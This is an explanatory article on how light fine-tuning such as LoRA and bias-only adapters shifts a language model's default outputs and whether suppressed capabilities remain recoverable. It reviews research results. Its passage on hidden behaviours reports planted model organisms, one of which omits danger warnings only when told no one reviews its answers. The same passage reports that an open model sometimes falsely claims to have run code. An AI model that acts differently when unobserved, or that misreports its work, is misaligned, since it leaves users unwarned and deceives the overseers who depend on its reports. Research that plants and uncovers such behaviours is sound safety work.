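# How light fine-tuning changes a language model's default outputs

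## Default outputs, hidden alternatives and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers first train it for weeks on a very large body of general writing, a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. They then fine-tune it by training it further, on much less data, so that it answers questions, follows instructions or declines certain requests. Light fine-tuning uses only a few hundred or a few thousand examples, or trains a small set of added parameters (an adapter) while the original ones stay fixed. Even this can almost completely change a model's answer to an ordinary question. It is harder to establish what happens to the old answer. That question matters to anyone who relies on fine-tuning to remove a behaviour, or who fears that it has removed something useful.

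### From prompt to probabilities

A model takes in its prompt as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, the network computes a long list of numbers, which each of several dozen layers revises, drawing on the lists at earlier positions. These numbers are the activations, and they exist only while the model processes that prompt. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer revises the lists. A large model has billions of weights, and they change only when someone trains the model again. The answer comes from the final layer's activations at the last position. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) points out that whatever the network encodes about a text earlier in the prompt therefore has to reach that position before it can affect the output.

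From those last activations the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies that token's term in the sum by about 2.7. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and equal logits, each token would have a probability of about 0.00003, but training makes the distribution far less even. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

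The rule for picking tokens affects which outputs a user sees. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples drawn from it. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so an alternative with a probability of 30% never appears, however often a user repeats the question. Plain random sampling would produce it about three times in ten.

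### How each stage of training changes the weights

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the actual next token across trillions of tokens of text. Supervised fine-tuning does the same with prompts paired with chosen answers. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls it "no different from pre-training", which is right about the objective, though developers often count only the errors on the answer, not those on the prompt.

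Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it generates itself. The model produces an answer, a scoring rule or a second model rates it, and the update makes highly rated answers more probable. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) distinguishes training on a fixed corpus from training on data gathered from the model's own outputs. An answer the model practically never samples therefore cannot earn a reward. Many developers also use preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the better of two candidate answers.

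Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole pipeline of an open family of models, which begins with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a figure of 45 billion tokens for everything after base training, less than 1% as much. The gap in calendar time is smaller for the larger Olmo model, about 47 days for base training and 9 for the later stages, partly because the team ran each later stage several times to find good settings. Fine-tuning can change a model's judgments with far fewer than 45 billion tokens. Laubrock changed how one model judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text by adding 1,994 labelled examples to 20,000 ordinary conversations. The examples were correctly labelled and came from news articles.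 The model's judgments improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages.

### Defaults and capabilities

A model's default output is what it produces most often when the prompt contains no special instruction or cue. A capability is something it can produce under suitable conditions, even if it rarely does so by default. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as a measurable behaviour that stays well above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. It distinguishes latent capabilities, which a prompt or a direct intervention on the activations can bring out, from absent ones, which the model needs training to acquire.

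*Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) describes three models that had learned content without the usual cause-and-effect structure but did not express it under standard prompts. When explicitly asked for it, they produced it in 80 to 87% of trials, though these trials were exploratory and numbered only 90.

Deciding whether a model can do a task requires some probability threshold, because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. Even a program that drew tokens at random would eventually print a correct proof, but that wouldn't show it could do mathematics. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore uses two cut-offs. Success is practically impossible below the lower one, reliable above the higher one, and uncertain in between. Much of what people call "hidden" in a model falls in this uncertain range.

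### A worked example

Suppose each possible answer to a question is a single token, and a base model gives answer A with probability 0.90, answer B with probability 0.05, and all other answers with a combined probability of 0.05. Fine-tuning then raises B's logit by 4 and leaves the other logits unchanged. Later, a user finds a prompt that raises A's logit by 2.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Everything else |
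| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| After fine-tuning (B's logit up by 4) | 24.5% | 74.2% | 1.4% |
| Fine-tuned model, new prompt (A's logit up by 2) | 70.5% | 28.9% | 0.5% |

The default has changed from A to B and back, although the model could produce A throughout. Under greedy decoding the change would look total, because the model would output only A, then only B, then only A again.

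The reason is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, because changes to logits add up there. A starts ahead of B by ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. Fine-tuning subtracts 4, which leaves A behind by 1.11, and the prompt adds 2, which puts A ahead by 0.89. Near the crossing point, a small change in logits is enough to switch the default. If fine-tuning had raised B's logit by 2.8, A would still lead by 51% to 46%, but an increase of 3.0 would put B ahead by the same margin. If A had started at one in a billion, the helpful prompt on the base model would have raised it to only about seven in a billion, too rare for users to notice.

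Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so raising B's logit by 4 gives the same probabilities as lowering every other answer's logit by 4. Someone who sees only the outputs therefore cannot tell whether training raised B's logit or lowered the others.

Real fine-tuning changes many logits at once, by amounts that vary with the prompt. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model whose internal features stay fixed. In that model, the first training step is proportional to the difference between the new distribution of answers and the old one. If answer A started with probability 0.90 and B with 0.05, and every fine-tuning example gave B, the first step would raise B's logit in proportion to 0.95 and also directly lower A's in proportion to 0.90.

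The adding-up has better support. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, yes-or-no questions about whether it would say certain things. They pushed it towards answers typical of, for instance, a psychopathic persona in two ways. They put up to 128 example exchanges in the prompt, and they added a steering vector, a fixed vector, to its activations. A short formula fitted the results:

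log-odds of the persona's answer = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, b reflects the starting point, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a 0.98 correlation with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples would flip the answer. The experiments mostly covered choices between two options. Very strong steering broke the pattern, and in some other models steering had no clear effect. Fine-tuning also does more than add one fixed vector to a base model. Still, the results show that a smooth change in log-odds can produce an abrupt change in behaviour.

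A log-odds shift of 2 from a prompt is not unusual either. Laubrock added one sentence to the prompt stating what share of the texts came from an AI, and changed the stated share from 20% to 80%. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by 2.77 in response. Most fine-tuned models shifted by more than that, while base models shifted by less.

### What "still there" can mean

Someone who maintains that fine-tuning leaves the original model intact may be making any of three claims:

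- The original weights are unchanged.
- The fine-tuned model still encodes the original knowledge, in the sense that its activations carry it.
- The original behaviour is still obtainable from the fine-tuned model, by some prompt or by a little more training.

An adapter such as LoRA freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so the claim about weights is true by construction, but the frozen weights establish nothing more. Switching the adapter off restores the old model exactly, but this doesn't show what the model retains with the adapter on. With it on, the altered layers pass different activations to later layers, which may no longer receive information they used to.

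A model can retain knowledge for a while even after fine-tuning changes its original weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes those weights from the first step, so Lin rejects the popular picture of safety training as a removable filter over a neutral core. Luo and colleagues trained a small model on passages in English or French, then on English alone. The model almost stopped producing French well before the hundredth step. Until about that step, however, its activations still distinguished coherent French sentences from shuffled ones, and it recovered French immediately once French text returned to the training data. Later, the internal distinction faded and relearning became much slower. In larger code-writing models, the researchers found a similar gap between outputs and retained knowledge only in limited cases.

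A model's activations can encode the right answer even when the model doesn't give it. In Laubrock's task of telling human-written from AI-written text, simple classifiers reading the activations separated the texts well in all six model families, but the models' own answers were often at or below chance. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt helped most models, though two of the fine-tuned ones stayed below chance on chat messages. A classifier that used only word counts did about as well as those reading the activations, so surface features of the texts were enough to tell them apart. Fine-tuning can also close the gap between activations and answers. When models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", every model's activations encoded the truth almost perfectly. Several base models still answered poorly, and fine-tuning corrected their answers.

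Researchers test the claims about knowledge and behaviour in three ways. They train simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's activations to see whether information is present even when the answers do not reflect it. They compare how quickly the model relearns a behaviour with how quickly a comparable model that never had the behaviour learns it. They also change the prompt's wording, context or examples to see whether the old output returns without further training.

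### Where latent material comes from

Latent material is anything in a model that does not show in its default outputs but that someone could recover. Some of it comes from pretraining, like the French in Luo and colleagues' bilingual model, and some remains from an earlier round of fine-tuning. Many experiments depend on the second kind, because researchers can plant a behaviour and then be certain it is there. They call a model prepared this way a model organism.

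Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, built five model organisms, each with a planted behaviour. One failed to warn users of obvious dangers, but only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its responses. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt elicited the planted behaviours no more often from these models than from controls that lacked them. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, including the controls, on 450 blatant examples of the relevant behaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters. After this, each model organism showed its planted behaviour more strongly than its control did.

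The experiments also covered behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly released model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training only 5% of the adapter's parameters produced 64% as much fabrication as training the full adapter. The corresponding figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search of prompts had never found. These results don't show that the habit of fabrication came from pretraining, because the developer's own earlier fine-tuning of Qwen3.6 may have created or strengthened it.

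Where a behaviour came from probably affects how well a result about it generalises. A planted behaviour is recent and narrow and usually has a known trigger, whereas a language learned in pretraining comes from a vast amount of text and is entangled with much else that the model does. A method that uncovers or erases planted behaviours may work less well on a language learned in pretraining. Determining a behaviour's origin requires the base model and preferably the checkpoints between it and the final model, which the Olmo 3 team released but most developers do not release.

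## What an adapter adds to frozen weights

The most common kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. When a small adapter succeeds at a task, its size doesn't show that the base model could already do the task, although some researchers draw that conclusion because adapters contain so few numbers. The conclusion may still be true in particular cases.

### The arithmetic of LoRA

Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, several to a layer. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. A matrix W in either block turns a list of activations x into a new list, Wx. Full fine-tuning changes the entries of W. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B:

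y = Wx + (α/r)·BAx

Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models with about 8 billion weights. A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. The developer chooses r, the rank. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to r numbers, and B expands those back to 4,096. The constant α sets the strength of the addition. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that favour an α of twice the rank, which makes the factor α/r equal to 2.

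At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each. Training therefore adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of the 16,777,216 in W, or 0.39% as many. LoRA rests on the hypothesis that the change fine-tuning needs to make to W has low rank, even if W itself does not.

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapted model is identical to the base model at first. *Not How Many, But Which* (Sehanobish and Lovering, 2026) points out that changing A has no effect on the output while B is zero, so the first training step changes only B.

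As a small example of what the product BA does, suppose the lists have three numbers, the rank and α/r are both 1, and W returns its input unchanged. Let A be the row (1, 0, −1) and B the column (0, 2, 0).

| Input x | Ax | Addition BAx | Output without adapter | Output with adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 1, 1) | 2 | (0, 4, 0) | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 5, 1) |
| (1, 5, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 5, 1) | (1, 5, 1) |
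| (1, 0, 2) | −1 | (0, −2, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | (1, −2, 2) |

In a rank-1 adapter, for example, A might subtract the third input number from the first, and B might add twice the result to the second output number. The adapter is said to read one direction and write another. The input determines the size and sign of the addition, but not its direction. A rank-8 adapter is the sum of eight such pairs.

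The eight pairs are not unique, however. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) gives a short proof: for any invertible r-by-r matrix M, BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA). Infinitely many pairs of thin matrices therefore produce exactly the same model, so any single row of A is an accident of training. At rank 1, only the scale and sign can vary, which is why people who want to interpret adapters often choose it, but one direction per matrix then has to carry everything the fine-tuning changed.

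### Removing an adapter and merging it

Since W never changed, deleting the added term restores the base model exactly. A developer can instead merge the adapter by computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the result in place of W. In the example above, this would change the second row of W from (0, 1, 0) to (2, 1, −2). The merged model gives the same outputs as the model with a separate adapter, apart from rounding, and avoids the extra computation that He and colleagues note a separate adapter needs.

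Merging rewrites the stored weights, so a model trained with adapters may be released without its original weights. Anyone who has A and B can recover the originals, up to rounding, by subtracting their product, but someone who downloads only the merged file cannot. ReLoRA, one of the variants in He and colleagues' review, repeatedly trains an adapter, merges it and starts a new one. The ranks can add up, so ten rounds at rank 8 can change W by a matrix of rank 80.

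### How a low-rank update can change any answer

A rank-8 adapter changes the result for practically every real input. The result stays the same only if the input is exactly perpendicular to all eight directions that the adapter's matrix A picks out. Such inputs span 4,088 of the 4,096 dimensions, but even a randomly oriented input typically has about 4% of its length in the other eight, and training can move A towards directions in which the activations are large. If almost every prompt has a similar component along those directions, the adapter adds almost the same vector each time and works like a constant steering vector.

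Developers also usually adapt several matrices in every layer, and each change alters the input to the next layer. The final effect on the logits doesn't have to be large to change the default output. In the worked example with answers A and B, a shift of about 3 in log-odds overturned a 90% default.

The rank does limit how many independent adjustments the adapter can make to each matrix. Full fine-tuning can change how W treats all 4,096 input directions separately. The two methods' update rules are closely related. Let G be the gradient, the matrix that indicates how the training error changes with each entry of W, and let η be the step size. Full fine-tuning changes W by −ηG. If A stays fixed, one LoRA step has the effect of changing W by

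−η(α/r)²·G·AᵀA

The factor AᵀA removes the part of the gradient along input directions that A maps to zero. This is why He and colleagues describe LoRA as a gradient compressor. When A is also trained, the update gains a second term, and the input directions that A responds to can change.

The restriction often does little harm to performance. He et al. ran more than 3,000 experiments on 22 tasks and found that plain LoRA, with well-chosen settings, matched or beat most of its more elaborate variants. The learning rate mattered more than any other setting. They report that LoRA still falls short of full fine-tuning on complex tasks. They also cite evidence that LoRA shifts token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does, and mostly in places such as the start of a sentence.

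### Training one vector per layer

Bias-only training adds even less, dropping A altogether. It trains one vector per layer, which the model adds to that layer's output regardless of the input. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 activations per position, that comes to 131,072 numbers.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, compared this with rank-4 LoRA and full training. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the model's final answer to a mathematics problem was correct and in the required box. These are the percentages of correct answers after training and testing on MATH, a set of competition problems:

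| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 1.5 | 28.7 | 0.8 | 32.5 |
| One vector per layer | 51.4 | 65.3 | 22.1 | 50.8 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 53.7 | 69.4 | 24.3 | 50.4 |
| Full training | 44.5 | 70.4 | 27.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors recover most of the gain in every column. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they matched full training for the Instruct model and fell 5 to 7 points short for the other three. Sinii and colleagues' figures in the table above put LoRA 3 points behind full training on Llama-3.1-8B, although they write that LoRA always closes the remaining gap.

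Two features of the table make the vectors look better than they otherwise might. First, full training scored lower than both smaller methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The researchers attribute this to the stabilising effect of training fewer parameters, but they tried only a narrow range of training settings, so full training might have scored higher with different ones. Second, the scores near 1% before training probably understate what those models could do, because correct answers outside the box received no credit.

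*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, examined what the vectors change by training one at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and leaving everything else fixed. With plain random sampling, the base model averaged 14.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, full training raised this to 43.8%, and vectors in all layers reached 42.9%. A vector in the last layer alone reached 29.4%. No later layer processes that vector, so it can do little more than make some tokens more likely than others, and it mostly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. When the researchers started the base model's answer with "To", without any vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain.

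In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the favoured opening was "Step", and its effect was smaller. The decoding method mattered more for that model. Before any training, it scored 11.7% with random sampling and 21.5% with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The fully trained model scored 26.4% with sampling, so greedy decoding alone achieved two thirds of the apparent gain from training.

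Vectors in earlier layers did better than the last-layer vector, and their effects are harder to explain as a choice of opening word. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector in the second-to-last layer worked largely through the final MLP block and made words such as "calculations" more likely, as well as "To". Moving whole sets of vectors between related models gave widely varying results. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the Instruct version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

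The model itself may partly limit what such vectors achieve. *Label-free steering* (2026) compares two sets of bias vectors for Qwen2.5-7B, one from 40,000 problems with known answers and one from the 500 test problems without their answers. Both sets fixed the same 129 problems, and only 43 others were fixed by just one set. This is much more overlap than chance would give, but some of it must come from differences in difficulty, since any two helpful methods will tend to fix the problems the model was already close to solving.

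### Rank-1 adapters in a larger model

Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained a rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible, on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. The training set was 1,000 worked solutions in which another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote out long reasoning.

| | Before training | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
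| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the lowest of the three recovery figures depends on the difference between 15 and 18 solved.

At rank 1, Ax is a single number for each token, so the adapter produces 448 numbers per token, one for each adapted matrix. Ward and colleagues looked at which words in the training text made each number large. A language model classified 22% of the 448 numbers as having one clear meaning, about the same share as for ordinary neurons in the MLP blocks. One responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before they reconsider a step. The team then trained a sparse autoencoder on the 448 numbers. This is a second network that re-expresses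 activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. The same kind of automated check classified 62% of the autoencoder's roughly 2,000 directions as having one clear meaning.

A direction that is strongly active on the word "Wait" may not cause the model to write "Wait". Ward and colleagues tested for causation by steering with the adapter's directions, but the results were inconclusive. Noticeable effects took more than 50 times the normal strength, and at that strength the model tended to backtrack. Their other causal test, switching adapters off, gave clearer results. The model still performed better than before training when all the attention adapters were off. It performed poorly with all the MLP adapters off, and on one of the three benchmarks it did worse than before training.

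### Where adapters act

Researchers use causal patching to locate an adapter's effect. They run the adapted model, replace the output of one block with its value from another run, such as one with the adapter off, and measure how much the prediction changes. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (Zuo, Huang and Wang, 2026) used interventions of this general kind on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with adapters only in the attention blocks. MLP blocks still accounted for 58.4% of the measured effect, because the adapters change the attention output, which the frozen MLP blocks then convert into a different prediction.

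*Weight Patching* (2026) notes that patching activations finds where information takes effect during a run, but the parameters that produce it may be elsewhere. The 58.4% figure is therefore compatible with every trained parameter being in an attention block. It also doesn't contradict Ward and colleagues' result, which concerned adapters inside the MLP blocks.

Sehanobish and Lovering froze A and trained only a subset of the entries in B. Training a random subset did nearly as well as training the whole adapter under supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, but it failed completely under reinforcement learning on base models. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 9.5% on GSM8K before reinforcement learning, 9.8% after training 10,000 random entries, and 64.2% after training 10,000 entries selected for consistent gradients. Standard LoRA scored 62.8%.

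The difference comes from how the updates accumulate. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradients at different steps pointed in similar directions, with average cosines between 0.61 and 0.85 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). In reinforcement learning, the cosines were close to zero, so most entries moved back and forth with little net change. The useful entries clustered in the first five layers and in the matrices that determine what the attention blocks pass on. Removing high-scoring entries from finished adapters reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones. The model's intermediate predictions still changed most in the late layers, so small early changes had evidently grown as they passed through the network.

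It is less clear whether knowing the location helps in training. Zuo and colleagues ranked layers by how much the frozen base model depended on them, then adapted only the top 8 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At rank 16, average accuracy on commonsense questions was 59.1%, compared with 56.9% with adapters in every layer. The best layers differed by task. In the smaller model, the top-seven sets for different tasks shared an average of 39.5% of their combined layers. *Specialist Mediators* (2026) reports the opposite result for Pythia-410M on GSM8K, where spreading adapters over all blocks gave better predictions of the test text in every repetition than placing the same number of trained parameters on blocks chosen by patching. The studies don't refute each other, because they differ in model, measure and parameter budget, but a block that matters in a patching test isn't necessarily the best place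 for an adapter.

### Old features or new ones

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested whether adapters only amplify directions the base model already uses. Prasanth K subtracted the base Gemma-2-9B's activations from the adapted model's and trained sparse autoencoders on the differences. The resulting directions barely resembled the 16,384 in an existing dictionary for the base model. Their best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.071, which Prasanth K took as weak alignment, slightly above a chance level of zero.

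The right baseline for a best-match cosine is the value random directions would give, not zero. With 3,584 activations per position, the closest of 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.067 on average. The learned directions were about as close to the base model's as random ones would be, which might reflect something new in the adapter or might only mean that the autoencoders had learned little about it. Prasanth K did not compare two dictionaries trained separately on the base model, which would show how closely dictionaries align even when their content matches. The adapted model also gave the same outputs as the base model on test prompts, so the study had no change in behaviour to explain.

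*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tests more directly whether fine-tuning uses machinery already in the base model. It studies "caving", in which a model goes along with a misleading cue in the prompt. The experiment took the average difference in activations between a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B and the base model, measured at one early layer on prompts without any cue. Adding this vector to the base model raised caving from 18% to 87 or 88% on test questions, while a random vector of similar size had no effect. The base model's own later layers could therefore produce the fine-tuned behaviour from a fixed change at an early layer, though the experiment tested a tendency to follow cues and not a skill like mathematics.

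### Whether few parameters can only amplify

Sinii and colleagues interpret their bias-only results as evidence that the skills were already in the base models. This interpretation rests on their stated assumption that adding a vector can strengthen features the model already has but cannot give it new ones. There are reasons to doubt that assumption.

Suppose a neuron in an MLP block computes max(0, u + v − 1), where u and v are each 0 or 1. It is active only when both are 1. Adding a constant vector that raises u by 1 makes the neuron compute max(0, u + v), so it is active when either is 1. The weights are unchanged and the addition is the same for every input, yet the neuron detects something different. Another neuron might already have detected "either", in which case nothing is new, but this is not guaranteed.

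He et al. also mention findings that tuning small, well-chosen parts of a randomly initialised network can give surprisingly strong performance. Such a network has no earlier skills to amplify, so the few trained parameters evidently build something new out of the fixed random ones. In principle, a small number of trained parameters could do the same with pretrained ones.

"Few" is also relative to the size of the base model. Ward and colleagues' adapter has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter model, but that is still nearly 10 million, roughly one for every token in the training set. The 131,072 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B's bias vectors take up 256 kilobytes at 16-bit precision, about as much as the plain text of a short novel. Training may use far less than that capacity, but the parameter count alone doesn't rule out that it added something. The argument that training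 added nothing gets stronger as the count shrinks, and Sehanobish and Lovering cite successful reinforcement learning with as few as 13 parameters.

The base model improved when it merely began its answer with "To" or used greedy decoding. This is the better evidence that these models already had much of the skill, because neither change involves training and so neither could have taught the model anything. But these changes account for only part of the gains. Training the same vectors on a model pretrained without mathematics would test the rest more directly. If the gains persisted, the vectors would be doing more than amplifying an existing mathematical skill.

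## Amplifying and wrapping existing capabilities

To compare a model that learned a skill in pretraining with one that didn't, researchers usually have to do the pretraining themselves, which in practice means working with small models. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, did this to find out what happens to a capability when fine-tuning makes it disappear from a model's outputs. They considered three possibilities:

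- Fine-tuning deletes the capability.
- Fine-tuning amplifies another capability that suits the new task, and the model uses the old one less.
- Fine-tuning leaves the capability in place and adds a small change on top of it, which alters the output. Jain and colleagues call this change a wrapper.

The outputs can look identical in all three cases, but a model whose capability was deleted should need as much training to regain it as one that never had it. If fine-tuning only added a wrapper, removing a small part of the network should restore the capability.

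### What counts as a capability

Jain and colleagues divide each input into an instruction, which selects a capability, and the data it applies to. If the instruction is to count the a's in a string, the correct function f takes the string and returns the number of a's. They say a model has this capability if, for every input with that instruction, a linear readout at some layer gives f's answer. A linear readout is a probe that multiplies the layer's activations by one trained matrix.

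This definition does not depend on the model's final answer, so a model that always answers wrongly can still have the capability. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is an idealisation, because few capabilities of a real language model work on every input. They compare such capabilities to an 8-bit adder, which can add, but only numbers that fit into 8 bits.

A wrapped capability is g∘f, which applies f and then applies g to the result. In the main experiment, f counts the a's in a string and g adds 1. The new task is to count the b's, but the researchers planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data by making many strings, or all of them in some versions, contain exactly one more b than a. If such a string has 9 a's, it has 10 b's, so g∘f gives the right answer without counting the b's. For an ordinary string with 9 a's and 14 b's, g∘f wrongly gives 10.

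An old capability f is strongly relevant to a new task if some function g makes g∘f correct across the whole task. It is weakly relevant if g∘f is correct only on the fine-tuning examples. Suppose the task is to continue a film review in the same tone. Recognising the reviewer's opinion is strongly relevant, while spotting negative words is only weakly relevant because it fails on phrases like "definitely not bad". Jain and colleagues use the word "wrapper" for the weakly relevant case, where they could often trace g to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the network.

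### The counting experiment

Jain and colleagues pretrained a six-layer model with about 3 million parameters on strings of a's, b's and c's from an artificial grammar. The training included five kinds of question, one of which was how often a given letter occurred in the last 40 positions. They varied the share of these counting questions about each letter. In the most lopsided version, 99.9% were about a and 0.1% were about b. In the most balanced version, 50% were about a, 30% about b and 20% about c.

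They then fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps on counting only b's, using a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. If the model had enough earlier training on counting b's, it learned to count them correctly even when most of the fine-tuning strings followed the shortcut. When it had very little, it generally did well only on test strings that also followed the shortcut. It also quickly stopped giving correct counts of a, so its outputs suggested that it had lost the old skill.

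To look for a wrapper, the researchers estimated which neurons' removal would most reduce the error on the old task, and set those neurons (here, rows of a weight matrix) to zero. In models fine-tuned on the shortcut at the lower learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the count of a's and made the count of b's worse. This method uses correct answers to the old task, so in principle the pruning itself could have taught the model something. But a network of this shape has about 10,000 such rows, and choosing 15 of them conveys only about 160 bits of information, which leaves little room for that.

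Probes gave similar evidence. In most conditions, a linear probe could read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model's layers about as well as from the pretrained model's. Its accuracy fell when the model had had little practice with b and the researchers used the higher learning rate. A model with so little practice learned to count b's properly only at that rate, so learning the new skill may have somewhat weakened the old one. The fall in accuracy also shows that the probe could not count the a's by itself regardless of which activations it received.

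In the last test, reverse fine-tuning, the researchers trained the fine-tuned model on the original task again. The baseline was a model pretrained to count b's and then trained to count a's.

| Model | Steps until it counted a's well |
| --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned on b, with ample practice on b in pretraining | 100 to 1,000 |
| Fine-tuned on b, with little practice on b in pretraining | about 3,000 |
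| Baseline | about 4,500, and only at the higher learning rate |

Models recovered fastest where the old capability was strongly relevant. A model with balanced practice probably has one counting routine that takes the letter as an input, so training on b keeps the routine in use. In the weakly relevant case, which had the wrapper, the model needed only two thirds as many steps as the baseline, but this head start is much smaller than one might expect from the pruning result.

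Jain and colleagues also tried to remove the capability on purpose by training models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. These models recovered about as fast as the others, and probes could still read the number of a's. In another variant, pretraining included two extra instructions that also meant "count" but appeared only with a. After fine-tuning with the usual instruction, the model could no longer count a's when given that instruction. It still counted them perfectly when given either of the extra instructions, provided b had been common enough in pretraining.

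Some of the experiments used Tracr, a tool that converts a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. One compiled model found the fifth-largest letter in a string. Its first block of layers sorted the letters, and its last block picked out the fifth. The researchers fine-tuned this model to return a letter of a different rank. At the lowest learning rate, training changed the selection step and left the sorting intact, which is close to a pure wrapper. Higher rates also disrupted the sorting. In a model compiled to count a's, the highest rate damaged the counting so badly that reverse fine-tuning didn't restore it.

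### Plot twists

Stories are a more realistic test than strings of letters. Jain and colleagues pretrained models of 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story came with an instruction listing features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. The researchers then tried to stop the models from writing twists, in three ways:

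- Filtering continued the training on data without any twist stories.
- Filtering with randomisation also added "Twist" to the instructions of stories that had none, so the model learned to ignore the request.
- Filtering with mix and match also replaced the label for another feature, foreshadowing, with "Twist".

Afterwards they trained every model on stories that all had twists. The control was a model whose pretraining data had contained no twist stories. It could already write stories, so any difference in speed should come from earlier experience with twists. A GPT-3.5 classifier with 92% accuracy judged whether each new story had a twist. The version that Jain and colleagues published in 2024 gives these percentages of stories with twists:

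| | Fine-tuning rate | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | higher | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering | lower | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering with randomisation | higher | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering with randomisation | lower | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Filtering with mix and match | higher | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering with mix and match | lower | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
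| Control, no twists in pretraining | none | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The control's initial 12% presumably reflects classifier errors and accidental twists, so it serves as a floor. Filtering alone left the models at 44% and 69%. Because it had barely removed the behaviour, the quick return to 81% and 88% is weak evidence of hidden capabilities.

The randomised models are a better test because they started at the floor. After 300 steps they reached 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control. The control caught up by step 3,000, a tenth of the length of pretraining. A model that can already write stories evidently needs little training to add a twist, which limits how large a head start any fine-tuned model could show.

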